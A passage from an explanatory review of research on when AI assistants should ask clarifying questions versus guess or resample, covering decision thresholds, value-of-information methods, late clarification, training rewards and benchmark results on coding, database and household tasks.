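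### Asking until the doubt is small enough

A simpler and more common method is to keep asking until uncertainty falls below a fixed threshold. The uncertainty about the sales request is 1.30 bits, or 82% of the 1.58-bit maximum for three readings. If the threshold were 50%, the assistant would ask about the months regardless of whether a mistake would waste a minute of the manager's time or a whole morning.

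The costs in the sales example imply a different threshold for each L. If the most likely reading has probability p, acting costs (1 − p)L, so the assistant should act without asking when

p > 0.95 − 2/L.

| Cost of a wrong total | Act if the best guess has a probability above |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Any probability |
| 10 minutes | 0.75 |
| 60 minutes | 0.92 |
| 8 hours | 0.946 |

A fixed threshold works if the stakes and the penalty for asking a question stay about the same. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) relies on this to derive thresholds for a robot instead of tuning them. In its table of penalties, carrying out an ambiguous instruction has a penalty of 5 and asking about a clear one has a penalty of 1. If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous, the robot should carry it out when 5(1 − p) < p, or when p is above 5/6. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has a penalty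 of 20, and the threshold between clear and unsafe is 18/19. If the operator doubles the penalty for questions, the 5/6 becomes 5/7 without new experiments.

Derner also found a problem with taking the probability from a vote among samples. Ten samples often agree unanimously, and every instruction with a unanimous vote gets the same probability. If that probability falls below the threshold, the robot never acts. This happened with two of the six model configurations he tested, where a system using only the vote carried out none of the clear instructions. Combining the vote with separate scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk avoided the problem.

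Dong and colleagues compared two rules for when to stop asking questions, one based on a confidence threshold and the other on the value of information. They tested them in two guessing games where each question cost 0.05. Identifying an animal was worth 1, and diagnosing a patient was worth 10. In one animal game, the agent had the right answer after eight questions, and the value-of-information rule stopped there. A 90% confidence threshold would have made it continue to a seventeenth question. In one medical case, the threshold rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The value of another question was still 0.70, so the value-of-information rule continued to a thirteenth question and diagnosed constipation.

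Across all tasks, the value-of-information rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, and it needed no tuning. It did worse when the penalty per question was high. In the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative at a penalty of 0.05 per question, but 1.38 against 2.28 at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, so this agent probably overestimated the value of its questions.

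Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had similar results with an entropy threshold. With a small Llama model, the threshold method asked 3.9 questions per request, while REVOIR asked 1.9 and gave slightly more accurate answers. When users could also correct the answer, the threshold method needed a combined 11.9 questions and corrections per request and REVOIR needed as few as 2.2, because the threshold doesn't depend on how easy a correction is.

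Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that a measure of uncertainty can also mix up two kinds of doubt. A model may be uncertain who won the US Open because the user didn't specify the men's or the women's tournament, or because it never learned the result. A clarifying question can resolve only the first kind. Their method, INTENT-SIM, therefore simulates several conversations about a request and measures uncertainty over what the user means, not over the answer. It was the best at choosing which requests to clarify in four of six combinations of model and task. In some of the tests, the system could ask about only a fixed percentage of requests and picked the most uncertain ones. That approach suits a service whose requests all matter about equally.

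Even when nobody can put believable probabilities on the possible readings of a request, an assistant can still compare their consequences. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-Guided Clarification*, apply this to software that decides where to put material in a mechanical part. An incomplete specification may omit where the load falls, for instance. Their system lists the possible readings and accepts a design only if it performs within 5% of the best known design under every one of them. If no design passes, it asks the question whose least favourable answer leaves the smallest possible loss.

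On 36 tasks with simulated answers, this took 105 questions, compared with 188 for asking about every open detail. Most of the saving came from the acceptance test, since applying it to the default design alone, without choosing questions cleverly, took 117. An assistant can use the same idea informally by checking whether the result it already has would be good enough under every remaining reading. The sales total fails this test, but it would pass if the company had made no sales in January or April, because the calendar and fiscal quarters would then give the same figure. However, the rule gives far-fetched readings as much weight as likely ones, so a long list of readings can lead to many unnecessary questions.

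### When the answer comes too late

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the assistant has already done. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building the wrong table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. Their model of the problem is that an answer can improve only the part of the work that doesn't yet depend on a guess. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that relied on the missing information, then

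value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

To measure the decline, they ran agents more than 6,000 times on 84 underspecified tasks from LHAW, the benchmark of shortened instructions. The agents could not ask questions. Instead, the researchers inserted a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task. They measured pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

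The table gives the results for two of the three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas consists of short jobs with online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of software repairs.

| Missing information | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
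| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, giving the model the goal 10% of the way through a task worked almost as well as giving it at the start. Most of the gain was gone by 30% and all of it by 70%. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted a file suitable for a spreadsheet, and the models assumed the wrong format. When they were given the right one halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions.

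According to Gulati and colleagues, information about inputs helped until about halfway because agents can find some of it by exploring. The evidence is thin, though, because each row of the table rests on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model. For inputs on MCP-Atlas, the difference between 0.36 and 0.33 is about one combination out of 28. The third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, was too hard to show much, since agents succeeded on at most 29% of its tasks even with complete instructions.

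The results on SWE-Bench Pro contradict another claim in the paper's abstract, that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than if it had never asked. Agents scored 0.68 when a constraint arrived 90% of the way through, compared with 0.56 without it, and late information about goals and inputs also helped. Only late information about inputs on MCP-Atlas left agents clearly below the baseline, by about two cases in 28. Late answers probably help more with software because an agent can still edit the code before submitting it. Some repairs were also so short that all five messages arrived after the first action, which makes the decline look flatter than it is.

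A late question can still be worthwhile if the consequential step hasn't happened yet. If the sales assistant realises that "last quarter" is unclear only after building the charts, asking won't recover the time spent on them, but it can still keep the assistant from emailing the wrong figures to the board.

Gulati and colleagues also observed at what point models ask questions when they can choose the timing. In 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks, the prompt warned that important information might be missing and told the model to ask the user for it. Of the three models tested, all from around the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often and slightly earlier than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3% of its sessions,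 compared with 11% for Claude. Its questions may have been worse, or it may have been weaker at these tasks.

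## Experiments that measure asking and resampling on the same tasks

The sales example favours asking partly because its invented numbers set a small penalty for asking and make the samples one-sided. Measured numbers would be a better guide, but few experiments test both asking and resampling on the same tasks, and those that do control for different variables. Richter and Papadakis come closest to a direct comparison, because they tested both on the same underspecified programming tasks with the same model, GPT-4.1-mini.

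### Twenty-five samples or a conversation

The experiment tested asking with simulated conversations in the style of ClarifyGPT. In each round, the system wrote up to ten programs. If they behaved differently, it asked about the differences, and a second language model with access to the intended program answered as the user. The system added each answer to the description and wrote new programs. Once all the programs in a round behaved alike, it returned one of them. Conversations took between zero and nine questions.

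The table gives the share of tasks solved. In the last column, the model had the benchmark's original description and produced one sample.

| Descriptions | One sample | Any of 25 samples correct | After simulated clarification | One sample, original description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 48.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 44.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 20.3% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
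| HumanEval, underspecified | 71.4% | 80.5% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 25.2% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

Both methods had help that a real system would lack. The figures for 25 samples are pass@25, which assumes a selector that never errs, so a vote or a scoring model would usually do worse. The clarifying method had a user who knew exactly what the program should do. It also generated up to ten samples per round, but it returned one of the final programs without checking that it was correct.

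Asking did better on three of the five sets. Its lead was about 25 tasks out of 378 on the incomplete descriptions, 11 on the ambiguous ones and 4 out of 164 on HumanEval. These margins are small, but resampling had the advantage of a perfect selector. On ambiguous MBPP, the first round of questions alone raised the success rate from 36.4% to 46.8%, while ten samples with a perfect selector reached 45.8%.

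Asking did worse on LiveCodeBench because the model mostly understood those problems but couldn't solve them. Restoring the original description raised its success rate by only 2.9 percentage points, so even perfect answers about intent probably couldn't have added much more. Twenty-five attempts added 11.6 points, because a model that understands a problem but gets one program wrong may get the next one right.

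The contradictory descriptions need a different explanation. Restoring the original text raised the success rate by 64.6 points, but asking questions raised it by only 2.6. For half of these tasks, the system never asked anything because all ten programs behaved in the same wrong way. When it did ask, it added the answer to a description that still contained the contradiction, and the model may have kept following the wrong half.

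Generating 25 programs with GPT-4.1-mini cost about one cent per MBPP task, so computing was not much of an obstacle to resampling. The difficulty is finding the correct program among the 25. A user who had to find it by reading them would probably prefer to answer a few questions.

### What happened on the tasks that led to a question

Harmful collapse, in which all the programs agree on a wrong behaviour, became more common after a clarifying question. Its rate rose from 23.0% to 37.3% on the ambiguous MBPP tasks, from 49.7% to 76.5% on the contradictory tasks, and from 31.9% to 48.4% on LiveCodeBench.

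This doesn't mean the questions turned correct programs into wrong ones, because a task can't count as collapsed while its programs disagree, even if all of them are wrong. Each answer removes some disagreement, until the programs agree on either a right or a wrong behaviour. By the end of the conversations, the programs for every task agreed, so the rates of success and harmful collapse added up to 100%.

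A fairer measure is the success rate on the tasks that led to a question. Before any question, 50.3% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks had collapsed, 23.0% on a wrong program and therefore 27.3% on a right one. The other 49.7% led to a question. The final success rate across all the tasks was 51.3%, so about 24% of all the tasks led to a question and ended with a correct program. That is 48% of the tasks that led to a question. The same calculation gives the rest of this table. The figures are approximate because they assume that the first round of each conversation matched the separate sampling runs.

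| Descriptions | Share of tasks that led to a question | Those tasks solved with one sample | With ten samples and a perfect selector | After the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50% | 18% | 37% | 48% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 44% | 20% | 40% | 63% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 43% | 9% | 24% | 15% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 24% | 26% | 54% | 74% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 47% | 8% | 26% | 11% |

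When the system noticed a difference and the tasks were neither contradictory nor very hard, asking was clearly better than ten samples with a perfect selector. The overall success rates are less favorable to asking, but they also include the tasks where the system had nothing to ask about.

Many tasks still failed after a question. Richter and Papadakis attribute this partly to the system asking only about points where its programs disagree. Suppose a user asks for a program to "find the maximum value in a mixed list" and wants the largest whole number. The programs all return the largest number of any kind, but differ on what to do with an empty list. The system asks about the empty list, and the programs agree once the user answers, but they still don't restrict the result to whole numbers.

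The experiment used only one small model in its conversations, and its tasks were short Python functions that researchers had deliberately made ambiguous. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes that extra samples could fix, but its samples might also converge on a wrong interpretation more often.

### Voting among samples that can also ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared voting with REVOIR, their method for asking a question only when it is worth asking. They built 380 test cases from 200 ambiguous factual questions. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who had one of the possible meanings in mind, and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

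Their voting method has the model write several responses, each either a question for the user or a final answer. The majority determines whether the system asks or answers, and a scoring model picks the best response of that type. Because this system both resamples and asks, the experiment shows whether more samples improve a system that can already ask questions, but not whether resampling can replace asking.

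The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when its first answer was final. Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, roughly measure how much computation it uses. REVOIR's word limits set how much the user can read and write before the method counts it as a burden.

| Method | Questions per request | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no questions | 0 | – | 0.495 |
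| One sample per turn, may ask | 3.8 | 2,600 | 0.541 |
| Vote among 5 | 5.3 | 18,900 | 0.545 |
| Vote among 10 | 5.0 | 33,600 | 0.553 |
| Vote among 15 | 5.3 | 52,300 | 0.548 |
| Vote among 20 | 5.6 | 73,900 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, low word limits | 1.9 | 10,600 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, medium word limits | 4.4 | 18,200 | 0.551 |
| REVOIR, high word limits | 5.6 | 21,500 | 0.553 |
| Model that already knows the correct answer | 0 | – | 0.619 |

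Scores did not rise steadily with more samples. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that voting outscored REVOIR's medium-to-high settings only by using up to two to four times as many tokens. Voting among twenty samples scored highest overall, but it used more than three times as many tokens as the REVOIR setting that used the most.

REVOIR doesn't save computing compared with a single sample, though. A model that decided for itself whether to ask scored 0.541 with 2,600 tokens. With low word limits, REVOIR scored about the same, but asked half as many questions and used four times as many tokens. That is worthwhile for a busy user, because the extra computing replaces some of their attention.

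The differences between the methods that could ask are also small. With 380 cases, a lead of 0.01 could well be chance, and the automatic score is only a rough guide to what people prefer. When eight people compared pairs of answers, they rated 39 of 96 pairs as equally good and agreed with the automatic score on 41 of the other 57. The gain from asking at all is easier to trust, because both methods closed roughly half of the gap between the score for a direct answer and the score of the model that knew the correct answer.

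Longer reasoning is another way to use more computing on a request, and it made models less likely to ask questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Scores improved only slightly and unevenly, and above the "low" level the model asked very few questions. The researchers think the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer rather than into deciding whether to check what the user meant.

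### When the user can correct the answer

In a second version of the test, the user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong. With low word limits, REVOIR asked 1.0 question per request, received 1.25 corrections and scored 0.564. With high limits, it asked 2.6 questions, received about as many corrections and scored 0.562. The extra questions did not raise the score because the corrections supplied the same information.

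Voting didn't benefit from more samples here either. It scored 0.562 with five samples and 0.552 with twenty, and needed six or seven questions and corrections per request in both cases.

The simulated user could check every answer against a written statement of the intended meaning, but a real user who asks who played Santa in a film might accept the first name they see.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a less helpful user, who brushed off one clarifying question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still had the highest score with two Llama models when the first answer was final. As the share of such replies rose towards 90%, its score held up while those of the simpler asking methods fell. This may be because REVOIR keeps its own list of likely meanings and can fall back on it.

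### Answering every reading at once

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when it answered directly, without asking questions or voting. When it reasoned at more than the minimal level, its direct answers outscored every method that could ask questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from the 1947, 1959, 1973 and 1994 versions, while GPT-5.4-mini named only the actor from 1947.

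The scoring favoured answers that covered every reading, because it didn't penalise length or information about readings the user hadn't meant. But covering every reading is sensible when the result is short. The sales assistant could send one message with three labelled totals, and the manager would find the right one in seconds. The approach works less well when the result has to follow a single reading. A program has to handle a negative radius in one way, and the assistant can't send the board three versions of the commentary.

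### Household tasks

The second REVOIR experiment used ADAPT, a text simulation of household work with more than 230 objects. An agent carries out a task, such as making an omelette for breakfast, for a user with hidden preferences. The user might prefer non-dairy milk, or want drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies.

REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users whose preferences appeared among the examples in its prompt and 56.0% for new users. A model trained to ask questions asked roughly five times as many as REVOIR and satisfied 44% of preferences. An agent that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR.

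The examples explain roughly half of REVOIR's lead over the trained model. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% and 49.5%, about the same as always asking, but with an eleventh of the questions. REVOIR also had the benchmark's scoring formula and used it to decide what to ask, but it had to ask all its questions before cooking, while the other agents could also ask while cooking. The experiment is good evidence that a few well-chosen questions can work as well as many, but it didn't include a resampling method.

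### Asking compared with a single attempt

Experiments on software repair use more realistic tasks, but they compare asking with a single attempt instead of several. In the Ambig-SWE tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, all six models solved significantly more of the shortened issues when they had to ask questions than when they could not ask. They still solved significantly fewer than when they were given the full issues.

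| Model | Questions per issue | Issues solved in the interactive setting | As a share of its rate with the full issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0 | 62% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.0 | 55% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.8 | 40% | Up to 80% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.5 | 28% | Up to 80% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 4.6 | 7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.6 | 5% | 54% |

The solve rates combine two figures from the paper for each model, one for issues where the agent learned which files to change and one for the rest. The first two rows are less certain because the paper's text gives much lower rates for Claude Sonnet 4 (41.8%) and Qwen 3 Coder (46%), which don't fit that breakdown.

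Qwen 3 Coder asked 50% more questions than Claude Sonnet 4 but, according to the breakdown, solved no more issues. Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first and then asked about what it couldn't find there. Asking didn't reduce computation either. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it asked questions and 65 when it didn't, while Qwen 3 Coder averaged about 65 in both settings.

Several features of the experiment made asking look more useful than it would be in ordinary work. The experiment instructed GPT-4o to shorten each issue until an agent could not solve it from the text. Real issues that lack information more often include a code snippet or an error message. In the interactive setting, the prompt also told agents that the user was holding back helpful details. When asking was optional and the prompt was neutral, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the shortened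 issues. Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions under any prompt.

The hidden setting may also have included some resampling, because Claude Sonnet 4 often tried several fixes within its one attempt. A fresh second attempt might therefore have added less than it would for a model that tried only one fix.

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, let the agent decide whether to ask. They used shortened versions of the same kind of issue and divided the work between two agents, one to edit the code and one to watch for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. The success rate with full issues was 70.8%, so asking questions recovered nearly everything lost by shortening them.

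A June 2026 revision changed the full-issue figure to 70.4% and added a rate of 54.8% for an agent that couldn't ask, according to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026). The revision also separated the issues where the pair asked something from the issues where it didn't.

| Issues | Number | Solved without the option to ask | Solved by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair asked at least one question | 344 | 153 (44%) | 227 (66%) |
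| The pair asked nothing | 156 | 121 (78%) | 120 (77%) |

In the first row, the number of issues solved without questions was derived from the overall rate by subtraction. The second row helps check whether the improvement came only from the extra computing used by the pair's additional agent. If it did, the pair should also have done better on the 156 issues. But those issues were easier, which left less room to improve. A stricter test would let the agent that can't ask questions attempt each of the other 344 issues several times.

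Kimi K2.6, another model in the revision, solved 69.4% of the issues with the two-agent method, the same share as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kimi asked questions on 87% of the issues, with an average of 8.7 questions, while Claude asked on 69%, with an average of 3.1. A user would have had to answer several times as many questions from Kimi to get the same result.

### How much the missing information matters

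Asking looks less effective on other benchmarks. Trinh, Luu and colleagues created HiL-Bench, a set of software and database tasks with missing information. With full information, agents had a pass@3 of 80% to 90%. With partial information and a tool for asking a human, the best agent reached about 30%. Resampling would not help because, as *HiL-Bench* explains, an agent can pass a task only if it resolves every gap, so three attempts that each miss the same question all fail.

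In another benchmark, SWE-Interact, a simulated user starts with vague instructions, reveals requirements over time and adds new ones after looking at the model's work. Scale Labs reports that the best models solved roughly half of the tasks when they received all the requirements in one message and a quarter when they worked with this user.

The benefit of asking seems to depend heavily on what the researchers removed. Edwards and Schuster's agent could solve more than half of the shortened issues without asking, so many of the missing details must have been unimportant or recoverable from the code. But on ClarEval, a benchmark of short programming problems by Li, Wu and Chang, models succeeded 8.9% of the time with ambiguous instructions and 89.0% with clear ones, according to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*. Restoring LiveCodeBench's original descriptions added only 2.9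 points for GPT-4.1-mini.

### Equal budgets and real users

No study so far appears to have compared asking and resampling when both use the same total resources, including the user's time. The CONTRA experiments limited every method to five questions, but all the methods were ways of asking. In the LHAW benchmark, agents had three attempts at each task, with or without questions. The large gain from asking about outcome-critical gaps is strong evidence that repeated attempts could not replace the answers, but the comparison did not count the resources needed to get those answers.

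Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do put a price on the user's effort. They subtract an amount α from the score for every question or correction:

adjusted score = score − α × number of clarifications.

With α at zero, the vote among twenty samples scored highest when the answer was final, because its 5.6 questions carried no penalty. Once α exceeded about 0.008, REVOIR did better than the other methods that could ask. If α is high enough, answering directly beats all of them. REVOIR with low word limits scored 0.042 more than a direct answer and asked 1.94 questions, so it would lose to the direct answer at an α above 0.022. The formula ignores computation, which is reasonable for short answers but not for an agent that runs for hours.

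There is little evidence from real users. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* describes 19 developers who used a coding agent on 33 open issues in projects they had worked on before. They resolved about half of the issues, and those who worked through an issue in steps succeeded more often than those who handed it over all at once. But the developers chose how to work, so those who worked in steps may have been more skilled or had easier issues. The study also did not test resampling.

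The TiCoder user study, which had human participants, comes closer to comparing asking with resampling. Participants did far better when they first accepted or rejected two tests than when they chose among five programs unaided, as a user does in best-of-n. But they all had a full description of the task, so their intent was always clear.

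## Training and testing a model that asks when it should

In most of the experiments where asking did better, researchers either told the model to ask or used a separate procedure to decide when it should. Otherwise, models usually answer straight away. Training can make them ask more often, but a model that asks about everything is a nuisance, so training and tests have to penalise needless questions as well as failures to ask necessary ones.

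### Noticing ambiguity without asking about it

A model that answers an ambiguous request may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these two cases using 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google. Of these, 575 have several readings. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Ten models answered the questions, and in a separate test the same models judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows five of the models.

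| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

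Nine of the ten models called more than half of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, yet none asked about as many as 5% of them.

It is generous to say the models "know" which questions are ambiguous, though, because GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B could hardly tell clear questions from ambiguous ones. A model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would ask far too often. The models may also have asked rarely partly because the prompt requested an answer. The models are also old. One table in the appendix lists the Claude models as version 4.5 instead of 3.5, but even those date from 2025.

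Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. If so, a sales assistant that finds a report for January to March may become less likely to ask which quarter the manager meant, even though finding the report doesn't show that the manager meant that quarter.

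### Why training favours a guess

Developers commonly train a model on the choices of labellers, who read the conversation so far and pick the better of two candidates for the next reply. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that this teaches models to guess rather than ask, because a question looks incomplete beside a full answer.

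In the sales request, suppose a reply earns 1 point if it contains the total the manager wanted and 0 otherwise. Sending the calendar-quarter total earns 0.6 points on average. Asking "Calendar quarter or fiscal quarter?" earns 0 because the question contains no total. If the reply is scored after the manager answers and the assistant sends its next message, a question that lists all three readings earns 0.95 on average, assuming the manager answers wrongly one time in twenty. A labeller who didn't write the request may favour the guess even more strongly, because they can't tell from a neat spreadsheet that it covers the wrong months.

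Benchmarks that score only the finished work also favor guessing over asking. A lucky guess about a missing detail earns the same score as a correct answer reached by asking the user, and it takes fewer steps.

### Judging a question by the answer that follows

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 is now part of the history of the subject, but later methods build on it. They used the same kind of search questions, with answers from several annotators, and treated each different answer as a user with a different intent. The model proposed six clarifying questions. A simulated user replied to each one, and the model then answered. The score of a question was the share of users who got the answer they expected:

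score = number of users with the right final answer / number of users.

Training then made the model more likely to ask the higher-scoring questions. In a version where the model could also answer directly, ties went to the direct answer, which discouraged questions that scored no better.

The researchers started from about 8,000 example questions written by GPT-4 and trained three small models. The table gives the models' F1 scores, out of 100, which measure how closely their answers match the ones users expected.

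| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Most frequent answers among 20 samples | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always ask, trained on scores for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Model decides whether to ask | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The second row is a resampling baseline. It is favourable to resampling because the system was given the number of different answers to return. Drawing twenty samples still gained almost nothing over drawing one, while asking a clarifying question gained about 12 points.

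Some of that gain had little to do with intent. Asking raised Llama 2's score on clear questions from 25.4 to 38.3, as large a gain as on ambiguous ones. GPT-4 played the user in these tests and could see the expected answer, so its replies probably contained hints. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that stated the answer outright, but the remaining replies could still narrow the possibilities. The models also learned less about when to ask than about what to ask. Llama 2's decisions about whether to ask matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random.

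STaR-GATE, which Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues published earlier in 2024, used open-ended tasks and simulated people with different personal backgrounds. A model that was given the person's background wrote an ideal response. The method then used the conversations that made this response most probable for the model being trained as training examples. When Zhang and colleagues scored questions by the probability of the expected answer, as STaR-GATE does, all three models did worse than with the team's own scoring method (27.2, 35.9 and 31.5). This may be because a question can make the right answer more probable without making it the one the model gives.

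### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

Both methods judge a question by its consequences, but a conversation may need several questions. CollabLLM, by Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), simulates how a conversation might continue and rewards a mixture of task performance, efficiency and engagement. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower reward that measures recovered intent directly.

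They start with a long, detailed description of a photograph and have a language model split it into separate details, each with a test such as "Is the car red?". They hide between one and fifteen of these details and rewrite the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant questions a simulated user who has the full description, then writes its own description of the image. The reward is

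recovered share = hidden details that pass their tests / all hidden details.

For every request, the assistant holds 32 separate conversations, and training favours those that recover more of what the user intended than the average. Nearly all the conversations recover the details that are easy to guess, so those details have little effect on which conversations are favoured. Training therefore mainly rewards good questions.

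The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 290 requests and tested it on 78 others. With one question allowed per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%, so better guessing does not explain the gain.

During this training, the assistant always asked as many questions as there were hidden details unless the user stopped it, so it never practised deciding whether to ask another. When the researchers let it decide, it usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average. It also learned to write questions at least 20 words longer. The reward doesn't penalise length, so a long question that draws out several details is an easy way to score well.

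### Comparing asking with going ahead

Recovering a detail helps only if the assistant then does better work. *CLEAT*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), rewards that improvement. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, the system runs the task several times after asking a particular question and several times without it. The value of the question is

average result after asking − average result of going ahead.

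This is the value of information for the model as it currently works, measured by trial runs instead of calculated from probabilities. The model can still ask its own questions when it goes ahead, so the measured value of a question excludes the benefit of anything the model would have found out anyway.

These comparisons train the main model to use the answers and, at the same time, train a small second model, the controller, to predict each question's value. In use, the system asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. A question's value changes during training. It rises as the main model gets better at using answers and falls as the model gets better at working alone. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

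The researchers used CLEAT to train Qwen3-4B with simulated users. The model's score on a travel-planning test rose from 26.7% to 63.7%, compared with 42.3% when it was trained on the final task result without the paired comparisons. On another benchmark, which tests whether an agent asks about incomplete requests and goes ahead with complete ones, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 84.0%. CLEAT also outscored CollabLLM on all six measures the researchers compared. Other gains were small, such as on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, where CLEAT scored 24.9% and training on results alone scored 24.2%.

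CLEAT could also teach a model when to ask and when to resample. Its value formula averages the results of going ahead without asking. If it instead used the result a realistic selector would pick from those runs, a question would earn a reward only when it beat resampling. The model would then learn to resample to fix a refund mistake and to ask when it was unsure about the quarter. The experiment didn't include this variant.

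A third kind of reward pays for each question as the model asks it, which gives more frequent feedback than waiting for the result. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave a model 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and took away 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, the model also received the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a new question with probability p of finding one is worth asking if

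0.3p + 0.25p > 0.1(1 − p),

or when p is above about 15%. A model that follows this reward closely will accept five wasted questions for each useful one. That may suit a long repair job, but it would annoy most people who want a spreadsheet.

The researchers trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others, separately for software and databases. After training, the model asked more accurate questions, found more of the gaps, and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and vice versa. This suggests that part of the skill is general, though 30 tasks is a small test.

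### How often current agents ask

HiL-Bench, where those tasks come from, contains 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. Each has three to five gaps, which can be missing values, ambiguous wording or contradictions. Most become visible only as the model works on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description.

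The table gives the share of tasks that models solved at least once in three attempts, with full information and with a tool for asking questions.

| Model | Databases: full information | Databases: can ask | Databases: gaps found | Software: full information | Software: can ask | Software: gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
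| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

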